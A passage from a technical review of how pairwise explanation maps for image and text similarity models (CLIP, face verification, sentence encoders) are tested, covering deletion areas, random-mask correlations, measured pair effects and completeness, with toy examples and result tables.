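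Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, set out to explain visual search engines, which take a query photograph and return the stored photographs that resemble it most. In their masked score $v(S)$, the set $S$ contains locations from both images, and a background, usually a blurred copy of the image, replaces all other locations. Their pairwise maps divide the joint effects in $v$ among pairs of locations by a rule from game theory, the Shapley–Taylor interaction. For one kind of network the result is a short formula. If the encoder averages its last layer over all $n$ image locations and compares the averages by dot product, the entry for locations $i$ and $j$ is

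$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,(f_i - a_i)\cdot(f'_j - b_j)$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the feature vectors at the two locations and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the background's feature vectors there. Hamilton and colleagues call this method SAM, for search activation map. For other networks they sample random sets $S$ and fit a quadratic function to the scores, which took about ten times fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods.

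The test of these maps runs as follows.

1. Choose an object that covers more than 5% of a photograph in Pascal VOC, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. Find the most similar training photograph that contains an object of the same class.
2. Take the outline of the object in the training photograph, which serves as the query, and add up the map's rows inside it. This gives one value for each location in the other photograph.
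3. In that other photograph, keep the locations with the highest values, as many as the object really occupies, and censor the rest.
4. Censor everything except the object in the query photograph, and measure the similarity of what remains.

A map counts as more faithful if the remaining similarity is higher. This test can distinguish the true map from the wrong one for the invented two-feature model. If the tester keeps feature 1, the true map selects feature 1′ and the score is 1, while the wrong map selects feature 2′ and the score is 0.

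Hamilton and colleagues ran this test on four image encoders. DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG11 were trained on labelled photographs, and MoCo v2 was trained without labels. The table shows the results on Pascal VOC, and its last two columns give the range over the four encoders. SBSM slides a mask over both images. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a function to the scores of images with some segments masked. IG SAM and Kernel SAM estimate interactions between locations in the last layer.

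| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 | Completeness error | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | – | 0.54–0.57 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.06–0.14 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.66–0.69 |
| SAM | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06–0.22 | 0.68–0.72 |
| IG SAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.66–0.73 |
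| Kernel SAM | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.65–0.70 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP perform best on every encoder, and again on COCO, where the scores for DenseNet121 range from 0.49 to 0.57. But the best and worst methods differ by only 0.03 to 0.06 on Pascal VOC, while a single method's score can change by 0.26 from one encoder to another. The standard errors are tiny, so the gaps between methods are not sampling noise.

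It is hard to say whether they matter, because the table has no random baseline. If a randomly placed region of the right size left a similarity of 0.45 on DenseNet121, LIME's gain over chance would be 0.09, three times SAM's 0.03. If the random region left 0.20, the gains would be nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.28. The published scores are consistent with either case. The one-sided test in the same study blurs the top 30% of one image and records the drop in similarity, so a score of zero means the blurring had no effect. Nine methods scored between 0.08 and 0.26 on that test with DenseNet121.

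The overlap column gives some reason to doubt that the joint test is sensitive. Overlap measures how well the selected region fits the outline that people drew of the object (intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect fit). On ResNet50, SBSM reaches an overlap of 0.55 and SAM 0.69, so the two methods must have kept quite different pixels, yet the remaining similarity is 0.74 for both. Either this encoder scores the pair about equally high whichever pixels remain, or the two regions share the few pixels that matter. Testing a random region would help to decide between these explanations. A region chosen by a first-order map of the retrieved image would also be a useful control, since that map doesn't depend on the object in the query. If it did as well as the pairwise maps, the test would give no evidence that the pairwise maps had matched anything. This could well happen with photographs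 that contain one prominent object.

Deletion tests are biased towards methods that work by masking, which may also help explain why LIME and Kernel SHAP lead. Both learn from images with masked segments, while the SAM variants work on the network's last layer.

Completeness error is the gap between the sum of a map's values and the total they should add up to, which here is the score of the intact pair minus the score of two blurred images. SAM has the largest errors, up to 0.22, because its formula is exact for a dot product but the experiments used the cosine. The errors do not predict the result of the joint test. On DenseNet121, LIME misses the total by 0.14 and still ties for first place with Kernel SHAP, which misses it by 0.01. Kernel SHAP's error is small by design, since its fit gives a weight of 100 million to the condition that the values add up. Completeness is also a weak requirement,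 since the wrong map for the two-feature model meets it exactly.

### Why a pairwise map gives no single deletion order

In the object test, people choose where to start, but Baniecki and colleagues wanted a test that covers every part of both inputs. The usual insertion and deletion curves need a single order of removal, which a map with pairs does not provide. An example with five parts shows the drawback of using a fixed order.

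This example has two words, 1 and 2, and three patches, a, b and c. The pair (1, a) is worth 3 points, the pairs (2, b) and (2, c) are worth 2 points each, and nothing else adds to the score. The table shows the best and worst sets of each size. The score is 0 with one part and 7 with all five.

| Parts kept | Best set | Score | A worst set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, a | 3 | 1, 2 | 0 |
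| 3 | 2, b, c | 4 | a, b, c | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, a, b | 5 | 1, a, b, c | 3 |

The best set of three has no part in common with the best set of two, so any fixed order scores below the best possible at size two or size three. Inserting the parts in the order 1, a, 2, b, c gives scores of 3, 3 and 5 at sizes two to four, and the order 2, b, c, 1, a gives 2, 4 and 4. A test that forced the map into one order would penalise it even though it is right about the pairs.

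Baniecki and colleagues drop the requirement that each set contain the one before. For every size $k$, they look for the set $M_k^{\max}$ that the map predicts to score highest and the set $M_k^{\min}$ that it predicts to score lowest. A set's predicted score is the sum of the map's values for the parts and pairs in it. They then run the model on both sets and add up the differences:

$$\text{area} = \sum_{k} \Big[\, v(M_k^{\max}) - v(M_k^{\min}) \,\Big]$$

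The scores of the highest sets form the insertion curve and the scores of the lowest sets form the deletion curve. The measure is the area between the two curves, which is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 in the example. For a first-order map, the best set of size $k$ is the $k$ parts with the highest values, and the measure reduces to the familiar test with a single ranking. First-order and pairwise maps can therefore be compared on the same scale. If both sets are random, the expected difference between their scores is zero, which gives the baseline that Hamilton and colleagues' table lacks.

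### The search for the best set

Finding $M_k^{\max}$ is hard. The smaller version of CLIP that Baniecki and colleagues tested cuts an image into 49 patches. With a 10-token caption, there are 59 parts and about 59 quadrillion ways to choose 30 of them. No known shortcut is guaranteed to work, because when every pair is worth either 0 or 1, checking whether some set of $k$ parts has a 1 for every pair is the clique problem, which has no known fast general method.

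Baniecki and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which starts from a single part and repeatedly adds whichever part raises the predicted score most. They run it from every part, or from a selection of parts, and keep the highest-scoring set of each size. They find the lowest-scoring sets the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, this can take a few minutes per image–caption pair.

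In the example with five parts, a greedy search from the strongest pair alone would start with 1 and a and score 3 at size three instead of 4. Repeating the search from part 2 finds the right set, but repeated starts don't always help. Suppose two words and two patches form four pairs worth 4 points each, for a total of 16, and each of these parts also belongs to one pair worth 5 with a part outside the group. Starting from any of the four parts, a greedy search adds a pair worth 5, then one worth 4, then another worth 5, and ends with four parts worth 14. At this size, the test therefore scores a correct map 12.5% lower than it should.

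This loss doesn't affect first-order maps, because sorting finds their best sets exactly. A poor search therefore tends to favour them, so if a pairwise map still scores better, its advantage is probably larger than the area shows. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between two pairwise maps, because the search may suit one map's pattern of values better than the other's.

The size of the loss on real inputs is an open question. Baniecki and colleagues list a better search as future work. Related work on image regions suggests the loss may not be negligible. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) starts a greedy search from a ready-made set of regions. For a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder, starting from more than 8 regions consistently improved the deletion results.

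For a short caption and a coarse grid with 15 parts in total, a tester can check all 32,768 sets and compare the greedy choice with the true optimum. A tester can also search on the model instead of the map, which gives a rough ceiling for the area. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, 2024) searches for small groups of decisive patches in image classifiers, using a number of model runs that grows with the square of the number of patches. For 59 parts, a plain greedy search on the model needs about 1,770 runs, less than a thousandth of the roughly two million masked scores that Baniecki and colleagues allow for a single explanation.

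### Results on CLIP

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with integrated Jacobians and several first-order methods, including Grad-ECLIP, GAME (an older method based on the model's attention weights), and Shapley and Banzhaf values. They used 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO. Each curve runs from 100%, the score of the intact pair, to 0%, the score with everything masked.

FIxLIP had the largest area on the smaller CLIP model. Baniecki and colleagues report that Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians failed to find the right order of importance. FIxLIP also did well on the larger CLIP model with 196 patches and on SigLIP-2, a newer image–text encoder from Google, but these tests were more limited. The comparison on the larger CLIP model leaves out integrated Jacobians because the code ran out of memory for captions of more than 24 tokens, and the SigLIP-2 test used 100 pairs and no competing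 methods.

The 1,000 pairs were also the ones the model scored as most similar. These are good matches, in which most words have a counterpart in the image. The results may not carry over to pairs that score high for a bad reason or that score unexpectedly low, which matter at least as much to people looking for shortcuts in a model.

FIxLIP's area shrank when the number of parts grew, and the drop could come from the fit, the selection of parts or the greedy search. With a larger grid, the fit has far more values to estimate (25,425 pairs for 196 patches and 30 tokens), so Baniecki and colleagues first select the 72 parts with the largest first-order values and estimate only the 2,556 pairs among them. The greedy search also has more sets to choose from.

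FIxLIP's parameter $p$ is the probability of keeping each part during the fit. The map did better with $p = 0.7$ while less than half of the input was missing, and with $p = 0.3$ beyond that point. This is expected from the design, but it also shows how closely the test resembles the method. That resemblance puts integrated Jacobians at a disadvantage because they do not learn from masked inputs.

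Later work confirms that the area depends on the quality of the fit, so two maps that estimate the same interactions can get different areas simply because one is more accurate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates the same Banzhaf interactions with a different algorithm and repeats the test on two CLIP models. Its maps reached a better balance of area and computing time than the original regression. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses the test on medical images and their captions, and treats whole phrases as single parts to keep long captions manageable. It analyses captions of different lengths separately because the quality of the explanations depends strongly on length.

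### Deletions that raise the score

Some sets that FIxLIP picks push the curves below 0% or above 100%. In one example, a photograph shows a man and a child smiling at a pizza in a restaurant. For the lowest-scoring set, FIxLIP keeps the words about the man and the smiling child but masks their faces, and the similarity falls below that of the fully masked pair. A first-order map leaves the word "restaurant" in the caption, and the score stays near 0%. For the highest-scoring set, masking redundant parts of the image and caption raises the score above 100%.

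A first-order map can show that a part lowers the similarity score, but only by the same amount regardless of which other parts remain. In the FIxLIP example, the words about the child raise the score when the face is visible and lower it when the face is removed.

The invented caption with the dog and the ball, where deleting a word raised the cosine, shows that a map of only word–region pairs can badly miss such effects. When its cells are rescaled to sum to the full cosine of 0.94, the map predicts what should happen when one of the four parts is deleted.

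| Part removed | Score predicted from the pairs | Actual cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ball region | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| dog region | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| "dog" | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Removing the dog region raises the cosine to 1, because the vector for the rest of the image points in exactly the same direction as the caption vector. The map suggests a large drop instead, since the region takes part in the strongest match. A map with values for single parts could show that the dog region also turns the image vector away from the caption vector, despite its matches.

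Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor performance of integrated Jacobians to this kind of gap, since its maps lack values for single parts and for pairs within one input. The explanation is plausible, and the same paper's image-grid test supports it. That test looks only at pairs between words and patches, and there integrated Jacobians slightly outscores FIxLIP when the image shows two or more objects. But integrated Jacobians also differs from FIxLIP in that it starts from derivatives at a hidden layer, and its reference input need not match the mask value in the test. Fitting FIxLIP with the word–patch pairs alone and running the same area test would check the explanation directly. If FIxLIP's area fell to the level of integrated Jacobians, the missing terms would explain the poor performance.

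In the invented example, the map's predictions for the dog region are off by 0.72, but this barely affects the area. With three parts kept, the map picks the set without "ball" as the highest-scoring, and that set scores 0.99 against a true maximum of 1.00. It correctly picks the set without "dog" as the lowest. The area depends on the map only through the sets it picks, so a map with badly wrong numbers can do almost as well as a perfect one.

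### Short captions and long lists of patches

A caption usually has far fewer parts than an image, which can inflate the area of an uninformative map. For example, a map for 10 tokens and 49 patches that gives every word–patch pair the same positive value contains no information about which words matter or what they match. Among sets of 40 parts, it predicts that the whole caption with 30 arbitrary patches will score highest and that 40 patches with no caption will score lowest. For a well-matched pair, CLIP will almost certainly give the first set the higher score. The uniform map therefore gets a positive area, while a random baseline scores 0.

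Part of any pairwise map's area may come from this effect. A tester can measure that part by running the uniform map through the same test. Only area beyond what the uniform map gets is evidence that the pairwise map reflects something specific to this image and caption.

First-order methods face a related problem. To delete parts of both inputs in one order, the tester needs relevance values on a common scale. *Tracing the Evidence* studied this in models that answer questions about images. When one such model correctly counted two dogs, the ten highest-ranked tokens from two earlier methods included no image patch, while option letters and punctuation ranked high. The paper corrects the scale by masking all of the image, all of the text, and then both. It calls the resulting losses $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ and gives the image the share

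$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

with the remainder going to the text. It then rescales the patches' values to match. This leaves the order within the image unchanged and moves only the boundary between patches and words. In a comparison of similarity models, a first-order method that scores the image and the caption separately could lose area for the same reason, even if both of its rankings are good.

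Joint and one-sided curves also differ in height. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, the method from *Tracing the Evidence* has a deletion area of 0.352 with only image tokens deleted and 0.180 with text deleted too. FlashTrace, an earlier method, has areas of 0.394 and 0.204. Both methods look almost twice as good in the joint test, but only because deleting the question damages the answer faster.

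Summing a pairwise map's rows and columns makes the imbalance worse. The token totals and the patch totals each add up to the whole score, so with 10 tokens and 196 patches, the average token has almost 20 times the relevance of the average patch. Ranking tokens and patches together by these totals and deleting them in that order would usually remove most of the caption before any of the image.

### Masking both faces in face verification

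Face verification systems decide whether two photographs show the same person by checking whether the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Researchers in this field were masking both photographs before the FIxLIP paper appeared. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) removes the most relevant pixels from the two faces, replaces them with a constant value, and stops when the similarity has fallen to the threshold. The result is the share of pixels removed:

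$$\text{deletion} = \frac{\text{pixels removed}}{\text{all pixels}}$$

If the test must remove 15% of the pixels before the system stops recognising the person, the deletion score is 0.15, and a lower score is better. Insertion counts the pixels that must be added to reach the recognition threshold. This threshold gives the test a clear end point, which similarity models without a yes-or-no decision lack.

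*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) applies the idea to a whole test set. It masks the top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on, measures the system's accuracy at each step, and takes the area under the accuracy curve. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) ran a test of this type on three standard sets of face photographs, LFW, CPLFW and CALFW. It found that gradient-based methods, whose maps consist of scattered points, often scored well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. To make the comparison fairer, it blurred every map before the test, so the results describe the blurred maps rather than the ones a user of these methods would see.

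Masking both images becomes awkward when one image is compared with many others. In face identification, a system compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of known people. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes masking the gallery photographs as impractical. It averages the probe's saliency maps over the most similar gallery images and deletes pixels from the probe alone, so deletion is again one-sided. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) also reports its scores per probe image. In some cases xFace, an earlier masking method, scored no better than chance.

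None of these tests measures which parts the model matches, even when they delete pixels from both images, because they rank each image's pixels by its own first-order map. The true and wrong maps for the two-feature model would tie again. Face photographs also make this problem harder to notice, because face-comparison systems normally align the faces first, so an eye in one image is usually in the same position as that eye in the other.

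The object test would suit faces better. A tester could keep only the left eye in the first photograph, use the pairwise map to select a region of the same size in the second, and record the similarity. Repeating this with the region at the same position as the eye, and with a random region, would show whether the map adds anything beyond what face alignment already provides.

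## Comparing map entries with measured pair effects

When a pairwise map links the left eye in one face photograph to the left eye in another, the entry is a number, and a tester can measure whether that number is right. The measurement has to isolate what the two eyes add to the similarity score together, beyond what each adds alone. It takes four masked scores. With $S$ for the set of other parts that stay visible, the pair effect of parts $i$ and $j$ is

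$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

The subtractions cancel the effects that $i$ and $j$ each have without the other. In the two-feature model from the discussion of one-sided deletion, keeping only features 1 and 1′ gives a score of 1, and the other three scores are 0, so the pair effect is 1. For features 1 and 2′, all four scores are 0, so the pair effect is 0. The true map contains these two values, which are swapped in the wrong map.

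Four scores for every entry sounds expensive. The 1,960 entries of a map for 196 patches and 10 tokens would need 7,840 masked scores. But the two encoders work separately, so for a dot-product model the formula factors into

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \big[g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)\big]\cdot\big[h(S\cup\{j\}) - h(S)\big]$$

where each encoder sees only the parts of $S$ that belong to its own input. If $S$ contains all the other parts, the tester needs the vector of the intact image, the 196 vectors with one patch missing, and the corresponding 11 vectors for the caption. These 208 encoder runs give every pair effect in the map. A cosine does not factor this way, but the same 208 vectors are enough to compute the four cosines for each pair.

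### How the answer depends on the other parts

The formula leaves the choice of the set $S$ open, and different choices can give different, equally correct effects for the same pair. Suppose a caption has one word that names a brand, and the image shows the brand's logo on each of two patches, a and b. The image encoder adds up the two patches but caps the total at 1, so either logo is enough for a score of 1. If patch b is masked, the pair effect of the word and patch a is 1. If patch b is visible, the pair effect is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, because b already supplies the match.

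Baniecki and colleagues found what may be a case of this in CLIP. In a photograph of a town clock, a patch of a sign showing the letter T and part of the next letter interacts strongly with another patch of that sign and with the word "town" in the caption. They suspect an effect of all three parts together. If so, the pair effect of any two depends on whether the third is visible.

Explanation methods that mask parts deal with this by averaging over $S$ in different ways. Banzhaf interactions include each of the other parts with probability $p$. Shapley–Taylor interactions put all parts in a random order and measure the pair effect given the parts that come before both members of the pair. Methods based on derivatives don't mask anything, but their results depend on where they take the derivative. Integrated Jacobians strengthens both patches gradually from zero. Their total reaches the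 cap halfway, so patch a gets credit only for the first half of the path. Hessian × Product takes the derivative at the intact input, where the total is already above the cap and a small change to patch a has no effect.

| Rule | Value for the word and patch a |
|---|---|
| Pair effect with b masked | 1 |
| Banzhaf, $p = 0.3$ | 0.7 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.67 |
| Banzhaf, $p = 0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.5 |
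| Banzhaf, $p = 0.7$ | 0.3 |
| Pair effect with b visible | 0 |
| Hessian × Product | 0 |

A gap between a map's entry and a measured pair effect is therefore evidence against the map only if the measurement uses the same rule for $S$ as the method. A tester who compares a Shapley–Taylor map with effects measured on the otherwise intact input will mistake differences of definition for errors in the map. The rule also has to fit the question. The last measurement in the example gives 0, which is misleading for someone who wants to know whether CLIP relies on the logo. Treating both logo patches as a single part gives a pair effect of 1 between the word and the logo.

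FIxLIP's entries are the pair effects of a simplified model fitted to the real one. Baniecki and colleagues prove that each entry equals the formula above applied to this fitted function. The function has no terms for three or more parts, so its pair effect is the same for every $S$. Where the real model's effect varies between 0 and 1 depending on $S$, as it does for the logo, the entry is a compromise between those values.

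### Predicting the scores of random masked inputs

Baniecki and colleagues do not measure pairs one at a time. They test whether the map as a whole predicts the model's scores on masked inputs:

1. Keep each patch and each token with probability $p$ and mask the rest.
2. Add up the map's values for the parts and pairs that remain. A first-order map has no pair values, so only its single-part values count.
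3. Run the model on the same masked input.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 random masks and compute the rank correlation between predictions and scores, which is 1 if the map puts the masked inputs in the same order as the model does.

The test uses ranks because most methods do not scale their maps to match the model's scores.

Masked scores take little compute for a model with two separate encoders, because every masked image can be combined with every masked caption. Encoding $m$ of each takes $2m$ encoder runs and gives $m^2$ scores. FIxLIP fits its explanations to scores computed this way. With 49 patches and 10 tokens, its default settings call for 7,096 masked images and 296 masked captions, so 7,392 encoder runs produce about 2.1 million scores. Baniecki and colleagues measured a speedup of more than 20 times in model time and about five times for the whole procedure, which includes the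 regression.

The 2.1 million scores carry less information than that many independent ones, because each masked caption appears in 7,096 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on the noise this adds to the estimate of the fitting error. With these settings, the estimate could be as noisy as one from about 284 independent masks in the worst case, and as precise as one from 2.1 million in the best case. Reusing masked captions would also reduce the computation needed for the test, because a 10-token caption has only 1,024 possible masks and a tester could encode them all.

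The experiment used 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO and masks with $p$ set to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At each setting, the FIxLIP map fitted with the same $p$ predicted the model's scores better than the competing maps did. The competing maps reached a correlation of about 0.5, and Baniecki and colleagues conclude that they are unfaithful to the similarity function. If the values were roughly normally distributed, a map with a rank correlation of 0.5 would correctly order the scores of two random masked inputs about two times in three.

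A good result is harder to interpret. The two-feature model has 16 possible masks, which are equally likely when $p = 0.5$. The wrong map, which gets every match wrong, still predicts the exact score for 12 of them, and its rank correlation with the model is 0.57. Its Pearson correlation with the model is $2p/(1+p)$, which rises as more of the input stays visible and equals 0.46, 0.67 and 0.82 at the three settings in the experiment.

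The wrong map does well because its row and column totals are right. Most of the variation in the scores comes from which parts remain after masking, and the totals account for that. The rest depends on which parts go together, and it makes up a third of the variation in the two-feature model with $p = 0.5$. If every part had ten equally strong partners instead of one, this share would fall to about 5%, and a map with the right totals and entirely wrong matches would reach a correlation of 0.95. A high correlation on random masks is therefore good evidence about which parts matter but weak evidence about which parts the model matches.

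Correlating the map's entries with measured pair effects avoids this problem, since the subtractions remove the single-part contributions. In the two-feature model, the four measured effects are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the wrong map's entries are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is −1.

A second objection to the random-mask test is that, like the area test, it resembles FIxLIP's own fitting procedure, here even using the same keep-probability and mask values. As a comparison between methods, it therefore comes close to measuring how similar each one is to FIxLIP. Because the masks are new, the test does show that FIxLIP's fit extends beyond the masks in its sample. It also shows that a function with only single-part and pair terms can follow CLIP's masked scores fairly closely, which was not guaranteed.

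In a less circular part of the same experiment, Baniecki and colleagues tested maps on masks drawn with a different $p$ from the one used in the fit. The map fitted at 0.7 did much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than the map fitted at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7. They take this as a reason to fit on nearly intact inputs, and it suggests that the map fitted at 0.7 reflects something about CLIP that holds beyond its own training masks. A fairer comparison would also change the mask value between fit and test.

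### Maps without single-part terms

The terms that integrated Jacobians lacks also matter in the random-mask test. A FIxLIP map for 49 patches and 10 tokens predicts the score from 1,771 values, only 490 of which belong to word–patch pairs. A map with only those 490 values is therefore at a disadvantage.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the map is used for. One of Baniecki and colleagues' examples is a photograph of an elephant and a white bird. The words "white" and "bird" have positive links to the one patch that shows the bird, but "bird" also has a negative value of its own, because removing it might raise the score. A reader needs that negative value to predict what happens when a word is removed from the caption, so a map without it should be marked down for that use. The reader does not need it to check whether CLIP connects the word to the right patch.

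For the second purpose a tester can remove the disadvantage. For a set $S$ of image parts and a set $S'$ of caption parts, the corrected score is

$$c(S,S') = v(S\cup S') - v(S) - v(S') + v(\emptyset)$$

This is the pair effect of the two sets, treated as if each were one part. When any second-order map predicts it, the constant, the single-part values and the within-input pairs cancel, leaving the sum of the cross-input entries between $S$ and $S'$. FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians are then compared on the same quantity, using the same kind of prediction. The correction requires two more encoder runs, one for the fully masked image and one for the fully masked caption. It doesn't fix the weakness with wrong matches, because all three subtracted scores are 0 in the two-feature model, so the wrong map's 0.57 doesn't change.

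Integrated Jacobians might still do badly on corrected scores, because its entries come from a hidden layer and the image encoder can combine patches in ways that no sum over pairs reproduces. A poor result there would be evidence against its entries, whereas the published 0.5 may only reflect the terms the method leaves out.

### Completeness as a test

The corrected score also explains what completeness measures. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, introduced integrated Jacobians for sentence encoders. (Lucas Möller is also the first author of the later CLIP paper, which spells his name Moeller.) Their derivation starts from

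$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$$

where $f$ is the similarity score, $a$ and $b$ are the two sentences and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the references. The left side is the pair effect of the two whole sentences. Completeness therefore compares the map with a measured pair effect just once, with everything visible, while the corrected test does so for as many masks as the tester likes.

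The sum equals the score only if the three terms with references are zero. To make them zero, Möller and colleagues subtracted the reference's embedding from every embedding, replaced the cosine with a dot product, and retrained the models on the STS benchmark. The best model's rank correlation with human ratings, measured with the cosine, fell from 87.6 to 85.9, and that of a model built on RoBERTa fell from 86.1 to 77.7. Möller and colleagues list as their most important limitation that the exact equality holds only for adjusted models. The later CLIP paper leaves the models unchanged, so its sum only approximates the score.

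Even in an adjusted model, the map's entries do not sum exactly to the score, because the method approximates the average along a path with a limited number of steps. Möller and colleagues measured this numerical error.

| Model | Layer explained | Steps | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| S-MPNet | below 7 | 2,500 | not yet converging |
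| RoBERTa | input | up to 2,500 | 0.01 |

For a sentence pair with a score of 0.82, an error of 0.005 is less than 1%. Errors in the lower layers of S-MPNet had not started to shrink after 2,500 steps, although errors shrank at every layer of RoBERTa, which has the same depth. Möller and colleagues conclude that the errors depend heavily on the model, so a step count that works for one encoder can fail for another. Checking the error takes little compute and is worth doing every time. The check is easiest to pass at deep layers, where an entry is least tied to the word at its position.

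BiLRP achieves completeness differently, by passing relevance down at each layer in shares that add up to 1. Eberle and colleagues prove that the map's entries then add up exactly to the score if the network consists of rectifier layers with no biases (constants that a layer adds regardless of its input) and the propagation rule does not discard relevance.

Transformers break these conditions because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by another such quantity. Vasileiou and Eberle address this by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass. They tested the result with SBERT on 300 samples from the STS benchmark, comparing the sum of the relevance at the input with the sum of the embedding's values. With BiLRP, the two sums increased together linearly, though not one for one, and they attribute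 the remaining gap to biases. With Hessian × Product, the two sums were unrelated.

If a map's total is unrelated to the model's output, its entries do not measure how much a match adds. The failure is also consistent with the perturbation results on the same models, where Hessian × Product barely differed from a random order.

We learn much less when a map passes the completeness test, since the wrong map of the two-feature model also passes. The test only requires the entries to add up to the score, so a tester could fill a map of 1,960 entries with random numbers, rescale them and pass. In a rectifier network without biases, BiLRP's entries add up to the score for every value of its parameter $\gamma$, including $\gamma = 0$, where it becomes Hessian × Product, so completeness can't be used to choose $\gamma$. Eberle and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0$ introduces spurious negative entries,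 which a small positive value largely removes.

Sarpong and Commey treat completeness as an axiom, a property to prove about a method before running it on any data. On this view, measuring the completeness error on real inputs tests the code and the number of steps, not the explanation.

### The share of the score in the strongest pairs

If a map's entries add up to the score, a user can check how much of the sum comes from the few pairs shown in a drawing. For 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues sorted the entries of S-MPNet's maps by absolute value and added them up, starting with the largest. The top 5% of entries summed to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

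On average, a handful of matches seems to explain most of the similarity, but the standard deviation is too large to assume this for any particular pair of sentences. In some cases the strongest entries add up to far more than the score, and many weaker negative entries bring the total back down. In others the strongest entries add up to a negative number. Some of the spread may come from dividing by small scores, since top entries that sum to 0.1 are 500% of a score of 0.02. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all entries to bring the standard deviation below 5%, and at least 92% to bring it below 2%.

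In layer 11 of S-MPNet, 38% of map entries are negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and receives negative relevance in the maps for layers 7 and 11. The output-layer map does not show this effect, and 95% of the entries at that layer are positive. A user who looks only at output-layer maps, or only at the strongest positive links, would miss what lowered the score.

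Drawings of image pairs have to leave things out, so what the reader sees depends partly on the rules for doing so. To draw BiLRP maps, Eberle and colleagues first pool pixels into larger squares and rescale the values. They then shrink every value towards zero by a fixed amount, which removes weak links. Finally, they cap the strongest values and raise the result to a power that sets how opaque each line is. They chose the amount of shrinking mostly to save computation, and they warn that a high power can hide contributions that are spread over many features. After these steps, the drawn lines no longer add up to the similarity score, even when the map's entries do.

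A simple remedy is to print the share of the score that the visible lines account for. If they sum to 130%, the reader knows that the drawing leaves out substantial evidence against the match.

### From a sum to a guarantee

Completeness proves only that the map's entries sum to the score. In 2023, Möller and colleagues concluded from this equality that the entries are "provably correct" and faithfully explain which aspects of the inputs are important to the model.

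Moeller and colleagues give up this guarantee in the CLIP paper, where they warn in particular against counterfactual conclusions, meaning predictions of what the model would do if a feature were different. They base the warning on work by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, complete and linear first-order methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Sarpong and Commey take this work to mean that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

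These theorems concern first-order maps, but they also apply directly to part of a pairwise map, because the row totals of integrated Jacobians are essentially integrated gradients. With the partner input fixed, the encoder and the final dot product form an ordinary neural network with one output, so the limits of integrated gradients on such networks also apply to the row totals.

The example with two logos shows the same thing for individual entries, without a theorem. The encoder in that example caps the total of the two patches at 1. An encoder that averages the patches instead also gives the intact input a score of 1. Integrated Jacobians gives both models the same complete map, with 0.5 for the word and patch a and 0.5 for the word and patch b. However, masking patch a leaves the first model's score at 1 and cuts the second's to 0.5. Because the maps are identical, no way of reading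 them can predict the right outcome for both models.

A user with a question about a specific pair can measure its effect instead of relying on the map. For the two garbage trucks that CLIP appeared to match by a logo, this takes four encoder runs, one for each photograph with its logo and one for each without. These runs give the pair effect of the two logos with everything else in place. The map can then help the user choose which of the 38,416 patch pairs to measure.

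## What to put in place of a deleted part

To measure the pair effect of two logos, a tester needs photographs without the logos, and something has to fill the gaps. The usual fillers are black pixels, blur, an average colour, noise or, in text, padding tokens. Most encoders were not trained on such inputs, so a lower score may be due to the unfamiliar filler rather than the missing logo.

### Damage that looks like lost evidence

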